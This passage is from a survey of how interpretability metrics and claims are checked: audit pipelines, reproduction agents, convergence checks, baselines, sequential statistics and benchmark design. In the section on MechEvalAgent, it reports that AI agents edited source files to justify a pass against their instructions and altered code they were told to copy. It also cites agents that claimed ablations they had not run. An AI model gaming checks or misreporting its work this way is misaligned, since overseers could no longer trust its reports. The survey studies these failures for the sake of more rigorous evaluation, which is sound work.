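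Results for single models are also very noisy. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP agent five times on the same depth-3 model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averages over 240 models are much steadier, but one run is weak evidence about any particular model.

Pando's models all come from one base model and one basic training method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much such choices matter. It used seven training methods to implant the same habits, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often. How easily tools could detect a habit still varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed with the habit, the base model and the tool. One tool, a language model trained to describe activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in these models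 but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating them. The paper recommends testing every tool on models trained in several ways.

The tools that failed on Pando look better on classifiers trained for ordinary tasks. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to detect things like spam, toxicity and sarcasm, and read the models' activations with a refined version of the logit lens. Across six tasks, a rule that checked whether a single token appeared in the lens's output matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions, and rules with 16 tokens matched 88.8%. On five of the tasks, rules with 16 lens tokens matched 91.6%, while rules based on 32 words from the text itself matched 74.6%.

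Gao and colleagues did not test J-Miner on Pando. In their sentiment and spam tasks, the words that matter are related to the answer in ordinary language, while Pando's rules are arbitrary. J-Miner also selects its tokens statistically, using a separate set of the classifier's decisions, whereas Pando's agents had to pick out the relevant tokens from long lists for ten inputs. The logit lens may therefore contain more information about decisions than Pando's agents could extract from it.

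## Automated pipelines that check metrics and claims

Most of the audits described so far were one-off studies, so a researcher with a new metric or claim has to rebuild the checks from published papers. Several recent projects automate parts of this work. They test whether the evidence for a claim meets a fixed policy, whether a study's code produces the reported results, whether a measurement was taken too early, or whether a method that needs little compute would do as well. None of them yet runs the full set of null baselines, oracles and repeated scorings on a new metric.

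### A fixed policy for submitted claims

AutoMechInterp is a small open-source project that checks claims about how a model works, for example that a particular attention head carries out part of a task. According to AutoMechInterp's *The Benchmark Contract*, any discovery tool may propose a claim, but only a deterministic evaluator decides whether to accept it. The researcher submits a bundle of four files:

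- a protocol with the acceptance policy and its thresholds, which stay fixed;
- the hypotheses, each about a component such as an attention head, a connection, a neuron or an SAE latent;
- the records of the researcher's interventions and measurements;
- a manifest of the bundle.

The evaluator then applies six families of gates. In outline, they ask:

- **Causal evidence:** does intervening on the component change the behaviour?
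- **Negative controls:** do interventions that should have no effect really have none?
- **Robustness:** does the effect survive small changes to the set-up?
- **Method sensitivity:** does it appear with more than one method?
- **Statistical rigour:** could chance explain it?
- **Integrity and provenance:** are the records complete and traceable?

Each gate returns "pass", "fail" or "not evaluated". AutoMechInterp's *Concepts* explains that "not evaluated" distinguishes missing evidence from contradictory evidence. A researcher who hasn't run a negative control needs to run one, but may have to drop the claim if the control fails. The outcomes place each claim in one of five tiers, which AutoMechInterp's *Verifier-First Benchmark* links to decisions.

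| Tier | Decision |
|---|---|
| Confirmed across models | Ready to share, with evidence of transfer |
| Confirmed in a single model | Ready to share for that model |
| Causally tested but unstable | Hold, and test robustness further |
| Suggestive | Exploratory only; run a confirmatory test on separate data |
| Rejected | Revise before claiming a mechanism |

The same bundle, protocol and environment should always produce the same tier, and the submission command can rerun the evaluator several times to check this. These reruns don't test whether the experiment replicates, because the researcher runs the interventions and submits the records, and every rerun uses those same records, including any mistakes in them.

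AutoMechInterp's *Compared To MIB* describes the two projects as complementary. MIB ranks methods, while AutoMechInterp evaluates individual claims, which can fail their controls even when they come from a top-ranked method.

There is little evidence so far that people use AutoMechInterp. It provides scripts that tabulate the most common failures, stress-test the evaluator and demonstrate the submission process, but the main pages of its documentation contain no results from these scripts, no submission counts and no names of outside users. It is therefore useful as a detailed design, though there is no evidence yet that its gates can separate sound claims from unsound ones.

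### Agents that rerun a study

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, presented at ICML 2026, go further by rerunning the experiments. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses several AI agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The agents work through a checklist of 23 yes-or-no items on three questions:

1. **Coherence:** do the plan, code, results and conclusions match?
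2. **Reproducibility:** does the code run, and does a repeat give the same results? One agent repeats the experiment from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so that it cannot copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results, allowing a 5% difference.
3. **Generalisation:** does the finding hold on another model or on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task? The agent gets up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset.

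Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten exploring open questions. The other ten were published repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

By this standard, 93% of projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, 80% on coherence and 10% on generalisation. The 93% figure overstates the problem, because an error in one block of code counts even if the next block fixes it. More seriously, in 11 of the 30 projects, the repeat did not match the original results within 5%. The most common coherence failure was missing error bars or significance tests, which affected 80% of projects.

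Some of the failures would mislead a reader of the report. One AI-written study of how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the repeat gave 0.72. The report did not mention that the original code used only the first 20 examples. Another AI-written report concluded that its circuit for indirect object identification "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about an earlier version of the system, Chenhao Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that disable components) when their code showed they had not.

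To validate the system, three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, with one person per project. The table shows the percentage agreement between their answers and those of each version of the system.

| Evaluator | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.3 | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| Sees the code but cannot run it | not tested | 57.2 | 20.0 |
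| Sees only the report | 84.7 | 26.4 | 24.4 |

Reading the report was almost enough to judge coherence, but not the other two. Part of the difference may come from the yes-or-no format. The restricted versions failed far more items than the full system, and a "not evaluated" option like AutoMechInterp's might have suited many of those items better.

The paper reports that MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 that they missed. However, its breakdown by question adds up to 68 additional problems, and the paper does not explain the difference. The additional problems also vary in importance. The system failed 19 projects for redundant code, an item on which it agreed with the human reviewers only 30–40% of the time. Redundant code may account for as much as a quarter of the additional problems.

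The agents also made mistakes. In early runs, an agent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded with stricter prompts, restricted file access and version control to detect changes. Agents still sometimes altered code they had been told to copy exactly, and they tended to pass ambiguous items. They also missed problems that people caught, such as one project's reported effect of a neuron, which was averaged over a single translation task instead of the full set of tasks.

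Bai and colleagues did not plant known errors in the projects, so the share of real errors that MechEvalAgent detects is unknown. Planting known errors would provide ground truth for testing the evaluator, as artificial data does for testing a metric.

### Deciding whether a reading has settled

A result can be reproducible and still misleading if the researcher measured too early. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) automated a check for this problem in research on grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns to answer new ones. Researchers often study grokking in small networks that learn arithmetic, such as addition modulo 59.

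The metric under audit is effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a weight matrix uses. If the matrix has singular values σᵢ (its strengths along different directions), the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σⱼ σⱼ².

It equals 1 if one direction dominates completely and 10 if ten directions are equally strong. A low value suggests that the network has learned a simple solution.

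Truong trained networks with different limits on the size of their weights and measured the effective rank of the matrix that represents the input numbers. At the moment of grokking, two of these settings had similar ranks, about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first was still about 42, but the second had fallen to about 12. In the networks that did compress, the rank measured at grokking typically overestimated the final rank by a factor of three to five. In a small transformer trained to convergence, the factor was 1.3 to 1.5.

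The audit takes logs of accuracy and effective rank during training and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the grokking step, the first at which accuracy on new examples reaches 90%.
2. Take the rank near the end of training as the floor, and check that it has levelled off.
3. Find the first later step at which the rank has completed 90% of its fall from the grokking value to the floor. This is when the reading has settled. If the rank falls from 50 to 7, for example, it settles at 11.3.
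4. Flag the run as censored if training ended too soon to observe this.
5. Set aside settings in which the network never fully generalised or its rank barely fell.
6. Compare settings only if enough of them remain and the statistic is defined. Otherwise, return no verdict on their order.

On modular addition, the rank settled a median of 18,000 steps after grokking, about as long as grokking had taken. This result used a 90% threshold. With thresholds from 80% to 95%, the ratio of the delay to the grokking time ranged from 0.65 to 1.46, but the delay was always at least 10,000 steps.

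The floor check matters because some networks held a rank of about 22 for a long time after grokking and then dropped to about 4. A run that stopped on the first plateau would presumably pass the check, and Truong does not claim that the audit can prove convergence in general.

The audit comes with nine artificial test cases, which include heavy noise, tied results, runs that end too early and a rank that falls and then rises again. Truong set the correct verdict for each case, and the reason for it, in advance. During development, Truong added a reporting feature to an old copy of the code that lacked two earlier fixes. The new version reported that grokking and compression followed "one clock" even though the correlation used for this verdict was undefined. The new version's own test passed because it checked only for the right words. The nine-case suite caught the mistake because it also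 required a finite correlation.

Truong made a second correction after adding more data. With five settings for modular addition, the time at which the rank settled seemed to depend strongly on the weight limit (correlation 0.95). With nine settings, the correlation fell to 0.29, and Truong withdrew the conclusion.

### Simple baselines built automatically

A metric can be stable, settled and reproducible even when a method that uses much less compute would score just as well. Ellington, Wang and colleagues had a language model build such methods in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (October 2026). They collected 36 prediction tasks from papers that had introduced deep learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Claude Opus 5 then made five attempts at each task, writing one script per attempt. Each script could run for up to 30 minutes on an ordinary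 processor and could not use pretrained weights.

They measure the result as the share of the published method's improvement that the baseline recovers:

simple baseline strength = (M_baseline − M_trivial)/(M_model − M_trivial).

M is the task score, and the trivial predictor is a fixed rule, such as always guessing the most common class. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means it matches the published method. MIB's faithfulness score for circuits has the same form.

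The median strength was 0.955 and the mean was 0.857. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical baseline matched or beat the published method. The baselines were weakest on six tasks with raw inputs such as molecular sequences or atomic coordinates, but they did well on other tasks with similar inputs. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no valid score, and counting these as zero lowers the mean to 0.796.

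"Simple" refers mostly to the computing budget, since 47 of the 157 successful scripts used a neural network library. The agents had no access to the test answers, but they could read documentation that gave the published score for most tasks, and knowing that score may have influenced when they stopped.

Ellington and colleagues designed the ratio for supervised prediction and exclude representation learning. It can still illustrate the problem with SAE metrics. In the random-feature experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, probing with a single latent scored 0.72 with trained features and 0.69 with random dictionary directions, where chance is 0.50. The strength of the random baseline is then

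(0.69 − 0.50)/(0.72 − 0.50) = 0.86.

This ratio is only an illustration, and neither paper reports it. It depends on the choice of baseline, since the Frozen Encoder version gives only 0.64. It is also sensitive to noise because its denominator is small. If the two scores in the first calculation each moved by 0.01 in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 0.78 or as high as 0.95. A pipeline should therefore report the ratio with its uncertainty and all three scores.

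### Repeated runs and early stopping

Automation makes it easy to rerun a test until a metric passes by chance. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, a metric with no real signal has a 5% chance of passing one test planned in advance. If a researcher runs the test five times on independent data and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and with 20 runs it rises to about 64%.

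Repeatedly checking a single experiment as the data comes in also raises the false positive rate. For a standard test on Gaussian data, checking at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gives a false positive rate of about 19%. Each check is another chance for random variation to push the p-value below 0.05, and the researcher stops early only when that happens.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this for interventions on models, such as activation patching. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is θ, the average score over all of them. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average lies within

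√(log(2/δ)/(2n))

of θ. For δ = 0.05 and 1,000 tests, this margin is 0.043. The guarantee covers one look at the data. To allow a look after every test, Asiaee gives the nth look its own smaller error allowance, δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and uses it in place of δ. These allowances add up to exactly δ over infinitely many looks, so all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a confidence sequence, and the researcher can stop at any time without invalidating it. The price is a wider margin, 0.095 after 1,000 tests.

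A second version narrows the intervals by using how much the scores vary. It works like a betting game, with one game for each possible value m of the average:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each test, choose a bet λ between −0.5 and 0.5 from past results.
3. After observing the score B, multiply the capital by 1 + λ(B − m).
4. Rule out m if the capital ever reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

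If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true average is 0.972 and m is 0.90, a bet of 0.5 multiplies the capital by about 1.036 per test, so it passes 20 after about 85 tests.

This is close to what Asiaee observed on GPT-2 Small. A circuit of 13 attention heads for indirect object identification recovered 97.2% of the original behaviour on average. The betting version needed 102 tests to certify that recovery was at least 90%, while the simpler version needed 1,875. Across the experiments, betting required roughly 10 to 30 times fewer tests.

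The method can also test interventions that seem likely to fail more often than others. It then weights each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate still applies to the declared set. The uneven sampling helps find failures, but in one experiment it doubled the number of tests needed to certify a good explanation.

A certificate covers only the declared interventions. In a small image classifier, Asiaee removed half the units in one layer and compared the reduced network with the original while swapping activations between inputs. The best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A certificate may also fail to distinguish between explanations. A circuit with only three of the GPT-2 heads passed the 90% threshold after 110 tests, almost as quickly as the one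 with 13. Asiaee acknowledges that the method cannot show that the metric is the right one.

Confidence sequences also don't account for repeated attempts in which a researcher changes the metric after each failure. For K planned comparisons, Asiaee suggests dividing δ by K. A pipeline with no limit on resubmissions could apply the same shrinking allowances to successive attempts. With δ = 0.05, the first submission would have an error allowance of 0.030, the second 0.008 and the tenth 0.0003.

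### A full run for a new metric

These projects mostly check claims and methods, but their parts could form a pipeline for metrics. Suppose a researcher proposes a new score for SAE latents, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A full run might look like this:

1. **Fix the environment.** Package the metric with exact versions of the software, the data and any language model that does the scoring. Record the thresholds, the seeds and the main outcome before the first run.
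2. **Score the null baselines.** Use SAEs trained on random networks, SAEs with random latents, and shuffled data. Match their size and sample count to those of the real SAE.
3. **Score an oracle.** Build artificial activations with known features, and score both the correct dictionary and a damaged copy in which each latent has another latent's direction.
4. **Reseed.** Score the same SAE with at least five seeds and calculate the minimum reliable difference.
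5. **Shift the data.** Repeat the test on a new source, language or wording without adjusting any thresholds.
6. **Report.** Give the number and the outcome for each check, with no overall grade.

The next table shows what such a report might contain, with invented results.

| Check | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, five seeds | mean 0.84, standard deviation 0.005 | pass |
| SAEs on 20 random networks | mean 0.79, highest 0.82 | fail |
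| Random latents | 0.62 | pass |
| Shuffled data | 0.50 | pass |
| Oracle | 0.97 | pass |
| Damaged oracle | 0.97 | fail |
| Texts in another language | no suitable data | not evaluated |

The trained SAE scores higher than all 20 random networks, so its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The metric would therefore pass if significance were the only test. But the average random network has a baseline strength of (0.79 − 0.50)/(0.84 − 0.50) = 0.85, so the metric fails if the protocol allows at most 0.5. The damaged oracle scores as high as the intact one, so the metric evidently doesn't depend on the dictionary directions. Researchers could still use it to measure how predictably latents fire, but not to show what a network learned in training or whether an SAE's reconstructions are sound.

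The pipeline itself also needs to be tested. Its maintainers could submit fake metrics and record in advance which check should reject each one, as Truong did with the nine artificial cases. For example, a metric that always returns 1 should fail on the null baselines, and one that returns random numbers should fail the reseeding check. A metric that counts how often a latent fires should pass the reseeding check but fail when compared against random latents that fire equally often.

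### Continuous community review

Fixed checks cover only the problems someone has already thought of. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that checks should come from ongoing public review. Their motivating example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how small networks learn the same mathematical operation. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the two impossible to compare.

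The proposal, which appeared at ACL 2026, has three parts:

- **A shared platform.** Researchers would post critiques, replications, negative results and unfinished experiments, and others could comment on them or continue them at any time. Much of this material now sits in blog comments, chat servers and private messages. For example, a comment on a forum post reported that a well-known circuit for indirect object identification recovered only a fraction of the original effect under a stricter test.
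- **Guidelines that can change.** Anyone could propose a rule, such as comparing every method with null baselines, on a page where others argue for or against it with evidence. Professional auditors could then draw on those pages.
- **Tracking what claims depend on.** Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If somebody refuted one of the assumptions, the software would mark the claim as doubtful and alert its followers. Language models could help trace the links, but people would verify them.

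Lan and colleagues warn repeatedly against treating a checklist as proof. They write that passing one can create a "false sense of rigor", and that guidelines should be one consideration among many. They illustrate the risk with a hypothetical audit of a study that claims to have found the components responsible for a medical model's labeling of short patient descriptions as urgent or not. The auditors reproduce the main plots and find nothing wrong with the data, the baselines or the choice of prompts, so they would have passed the study if they had not also checked its choice of metric. The study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with the alternative label, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite one.

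They also respond to objections that standards would restrict research, or that the field is too young or changes too quickly for them. They propose keeping the rules minimal, requiring evidence for each one and letting the community remove any that prove arbitrary. They expect general techniques such as activation patching to last long enough to justify the work of setting standards.

The platform is still a proposal, and it depends on people contributing reviews for which they currently get little credit. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews and replications as an incentive, but they have not tested the idea. They also leave open who would govern the guidelines and how to enforce them.

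### Cost, upkeep and thresholds

The checks take very different amounts of time. One of Ellington and colleagues' baseline scripts runs for at most 30 minutes. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes on an AI-generated project and about an hour on a human-written one, whereas human reviewers took 2.2 hours on average. Training SAEs on 20 random versions of a large model can take weeks. A pipeline could therefore run shuffles, reseeding and small oracles on every change, and test random networks only for new releases. Lan and colleagues expect exhaustive tests to be infeasible for the largest models.

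Maintaining a pipeline involves a conflict between keeping its rules stable and correcting them. AutoMechInterp freezes its policy so that results from different years remain comparable, while Lan and colleagues want guidelines that change as people find faults. Maintainers could do both by numbering versions of the policy and rescoring a fixed panel of older metrics whenever they change a rule. Even then, nobody could repeat a run exactly if a company withdrew the language model that does the scoring. Small software changes also cause problems. Truong's mistake came from an outdated copy of the code, and Bai and colleagues found incompatible libraries in published repositories.

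Automated checks also depend on thresholds that someone has to choose. AutoMechInterp's protocol file is included in the researcher's own bundle, so reviewers should confirm that it matches the standard template. Truong wrote down the thresholds for one experiment before running it. When the result missed one of them, Truong rejected the explanation that had seemed most natural. Writing thresholds down in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting them to fit the data, but it doesn't show that they were sensible.

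Scores can also be checked against published results. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M5 — Calibration*, part of a separate framework for judging interpretability claims, requires researchers to compare every score with at least one published baseline for the same task and model. Its example is a score of 0.48 for a causal variable in GPT-2 Small, which it calls competitive because earlier results ranged from 0.40 to 0.60. It also requires the score to be distinguishable from a baseline. This condition is essential because if a random network also scored 0.48, the published range would only show that earlier studies had the same problem.

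## The risk of letting one benchmark decide

Even if every metric in a suite passed its checks, researchers would still have to decide how much to rely on the suite when judging new methods. If each new method had to win on the same benchmark, researchers would quickly drop weak ideas, but also good ideas that the benchmark measured badly.

### The case for a scoreboard

The researcher Zach Furman argues that most of machine learning can get by with weak statistics because it has public benchmarks. Researchers can check whether a new image classifier improves accuracy on ImageNet, so bad ideas soon lose support. Interpretability has no comparable measure of whether somebody has understood a network, and researchers who import the habits of the rest of the field can easily deceive themselves. Furman points out that saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) each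 attracted great enthusiasm, then stalled when later work traced many of the apparent insights to noise or selected examples.

He illustrates this with a study of the 6502, an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely. Researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to it, such as disabling parts and recording what each part responded to. Their accounts were plausible but didn't explain how the chip works.

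One of InterpBench's creators suggested to Furman that networks with known circuits could provide the missing test. He welcomed the idea but pointed out that a realistically trained network may not have learned the expected algorithm, while forcing it to follow a chosen one may make it unrealistic. A rising score on such networks therefore cannot replace careful method. Furman advises researchers to ask where they might be fooling themselves and which test would reveal it, and does not conclude that interpretability needs a leaderboard.

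Genomics shows what can happen without a shared standard. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. They found that 86% used only one interpretability method. Nearly half judged the explanations by eye, and most reported just one to three successful examples. The percentages are approximate because the search terms included "attention mechanism", which also matches papers that use attention only to make predictions, not to explain them.

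Scores are less useful when each team chooses its own way to measure. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, describe this problem in research on recommender systems, which had no standard way to split the data or score the results. Papers used different measures of ranking quality, and in one case changing the measure changed the order of the methods being compared. A shared benchmark at least prevents researchers from choosing the test that suits their method.

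### Different tasks, different winners

A shared benchmark moves that choice to the people who assemble it. Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked about 55 models on every subset of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three models. These counts somewhat overstate the problem because they include swaps between nearly tied models.

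In Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, the model with the best average score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. Averaging favours a model that does fairly well on every task, even if most users need a model for one kind of task.

Careful selection can make a smaller benchmark agree better with a larger one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the correlation between rankings from random subsets of tasks and the full ranking fell as low as 0.54. Choosing tasks from the middle of the range raised the worst case to 0.87. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) also treats choosing datasets as a problem of preserving rankings. Both approaches take the full benchmark as the standard, so neither can show that it contains the right tasks.

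The same instability affects interpretability methods. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared saliency methods on eight image datasets. These methods included DeepLIFT, which scores pixels relative to a reference image, and DeepSHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT but requires more computation. DeepSHAP did better on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on a majority of handwritten digit images by almost every metric.

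Even the randomisation test gave different results on different datasets. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, had passed on handwritten digits in its original paper. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed this but found that XRAI failed on other datasets. They also used different networks for small and large images, so the network could be the cause instead of the data. Either way, a researcher cannot assume that a method that passes on digits will pass on other datasets.

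One finding by Gevaert and colleagues seems to contradict the earlier evidence that the deletion metric's ranking of methods depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. On ImageNet, deletion and insertion scores calculated with different replacements had correlations of 0.54 to 0.89, and they call these versions largely redundant. However, they calculated the correlations across images, separately for each method, and then averaged them. Two versions can give high scores to the same images and still differ on which method scores best overall.

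Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task in genomics. They trained three genome models to predict whether particular proteins, called transcription factors, bind to a stretch of DNA. These proteins recognise short patterns known as motifs, whose positions are available from a database of experiments. The researchers then applied five interpretability methods to each model.

The methods often contradicted one another. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, and one pair had a correlation of −0.021. For the 20 positions that each method scored highest, the most similar pair had a Jaccard similarity of 0.494. Two lists of 20 that share s positions have a Jaccard similarity of s/(40 − s), so this pair shared about 13 positions, or roughly two-thirds. Zhou and colleagues take the value to mean that methods agree on fewer than half of these positions, which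 understates the overlap for this pair.

How well the methods found the motifs depended on the protein. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif, the median overlap between the highlighted region and the true motif was above 0.5 for every method. For SP1 and TBP, overlap was close to zero for most sequences. All five methods would have looked useful on a benchmark built only from CTCF and useless on one built only from SP1.

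The methods may have failed on SP1 and TBP because the model did not rely on the motifs. Zhou and colleagues chose these proteins because they bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, and a model could predict binding from the mix alone. A faithful explanation of such a model would miss the motif. The deletion results fit this account, since masking the highest-ranked positions barely lowered the model's predictions for these two proteins, as one would expect if the evidence were spread over the whole sequence. The database correctly describes the biology, but it may not describe what the model uses to predict binding.

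### Optimising for one artificial model

A fixed benchmark also becomes less informative as people optimise for it. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), David Chanin describes asking an AI agent to raise scores on SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark he helped create. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly proposed a change, trained an SAE in about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally suggested ideas.

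The agent raised the best F1 score for an SAE from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching logistic regression. The average match between learned and true directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. A reader of the post reported that his own agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method, so logistic regression's score was not the upper limit Chanin had thought it was.

One of the agent's changes adapted a technique from a 2010 paper. The encoder first estimates which latents are active, then computes what the reconstruction misses and adjusts the estimate. A single adjustment worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more of the variance but tracked the true features less well, so optimising for reconstruction would have led to a worse SAE.

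Chanin suspects that part of the success came from optimising too much for this one artificial model. His first attempts to transfer the changes to language models gave mixed results. The new encoder broke at the setting that had worked on the artificial data, and at gentler settings he could not distinguish its effect from noise. SAEBench's metrics often moved in opposite directions, so they did not show clearly whether the changes helped. These results do not prove that the agent overfitted the benchmark, because SAEs for language models may need different settings, and a proper evaluation of one change could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

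Chanin's suspicion is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A method's score depends partly on its quality and partly on how well it happens to suit the benchmark. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, each with a true effect on quality and a separate effect that exists only on this benchmark. Both effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. On average, the best-scoring change will appear to add about 0.035, but only half of that will carry over to other data. With 10,000 changes, the best will appear to add about 0.054, and 0.027 will carry over. In this example, more searching finds better methods but also widens the gap between the apparent and real gains.

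Agents make this problem more pressing because they can try many more ideas than people can. One commenter on Chanin's post, who had automated similar research on probes, reported that a large early improvement had come from random variation. His team had kept a separate evaluation set for its main results. Chanin agreed that much of what agents find is probably noise, but thought the approach was worthwhile if even a tenth of their findings are useful.

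A hidden test set addresses only part of the problem. In theory, someone who has seen the scores of i earlier models on a test set of N examples can raise the next score by an amount on the order of √(i/N) without any real improvement. Private examples, like those in MIB, guard against this kind of overfitting, though Dehghani and colleagues cite studies, including one of Kaggle competitions, that found much less of it in practice. SynthSAEBench can generate as many new examples as needed, but an SAE can still become too specialised for the properties they all share, such as how often features fire and which ones occur together.

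Chanin therefore plans to build a set of artificial models with different properties. An improvement that holds across all of them is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities. A commenter suggested having a second agent search for settings where the new SAEs fail.

### Combining scores

A benchmark could instead average several metrics, so that no method wins by exploiting only one. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, does this for single neurons in the image-and-text model CLIP. His InterpScore is

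(S + C + R + H)/4,

where each part is between 0 and 1:

- S (selectivity) measures how well the neuron's activation separates images of a concept from other images.
- C (causal impact) measures how much the model's output changes when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled.
- R (robustness) measures how stable the neuron's activation is when the images are slightly altered.
- H (human consistency) is the share of strongly activating images in which people recognise the concept.

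Equal weights do not give the four parts equal influence. In Bocini's test of ten neurons, selectivity was almost exactly 1 for every neuron, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so it had practically no effect on the ranking.

The next table uses invented scores for two neurons to show how much the weights matter.

| | S | C | R | H | Equal weights | Double weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
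| Neuron A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Neuron B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

A wins with equal weights, though choosing equal weights also expresses a preference. B wins whenever C has more than a third of the total weight, for example when C counts twice as much as each of the others. Someone who wants to change the model's behaviour has good reason to weight C that heavily, while someone who wants people to recognise the concept might give more weight to H.

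Bocini supports the composite by showing that the average of S, C and R predicts human recognition better than S alone, explaining about 20 percentage points more of the variance. But S alone was easy to beat, because it hardly varied and there were only ten neurons. The comparison also doesn't show that equal weights are better than other weights.

### Can a benchmark say what an explanation means?

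Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, raise a more basic objection by treating an explanation as a statistic. It summarises a complicated function in a few numbers, much as an average summarises data. A statistic is useful if people know which question it answers. A counterfactual explanation, for example, answers "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Saliency methods are all supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing.

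Bordt and colleagues argue that a benchmark cannot supply the missing question, and they compare this to choosing between the mean and the median. Suppose five people earn 20, 25, 30, 35 and 390 thousand dollars. The mean, 100 thousand, is what each person would have if they shared the money equally, and the median, 30 thousand, is what the person in the middle earns. It would make little sense to test both on typical datasets to find the better one.

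Such a contest would also need a metric, which would determine the winner. For example, the mean is the best single-number summary of a dataset if the metric is total squared distance from the data, but the median is best if the metric is total absolute distance. Similarly, the pixel ranking that scores best on the deletion metric depends on what replaces the deleted pixels.

This objection applies mainly to benchmarks that do not start from a definite question. Once the question is chosen, it makes sense to compare methods by how well they answer it. Statisticians use simulations to compare ways of estimating the same mean, and Pando measures how well a tool helps predict a model's decisions. Bordt and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for studying how explanations behave in practice, and consider shared benchmarks an improvement on papers that introduce both a method and the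 metric used to evaluate it. They extend their argument to probes and SAEs, saying that researchers should specify which concrete questions those results can answer too.

### Usefulness or understanding

One could ask whether a method helps with a practical task. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for this standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend proxy tasks, which give measurable feedback and stand in for a larger goal, such as making advanced AI safe. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal.

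Their argument draws on their own work with SAEs. For much of 2024 they measured progress by how well SAEs reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what a lower error allowed them to do. They learned more from practical tests, such as their work on SAE probes.

Critics fear that this standard would crowd out attempts to understand models. If researchers must beat simple baselines on a practical task, work that reveals how a model represents something may lose support because it does not improve the score, while a method that does can keep its support even if nobody knows why it works. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the effects of theirs. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly endorses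 the pragmatic approach but warns that a proxy task may become a worse measure of the goal as people optimise for the proxy.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers can measure understanding with demanding metrics. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written explanation and checks whether the model still performs well. Another makes the replacements that should be harmless if a proposed circuit is correct. Gao concedes that none of these metrics is perfect and that researchers will have to replace them as they find flaws.

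Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strongest metrics proposed so far. These metrics therefore cannot rank today's methods, and researchers have to use weaker ones. Stricter metrics also make results look less impressive, which discourages researchers from using them. He proposes that the field value rigour more highly.

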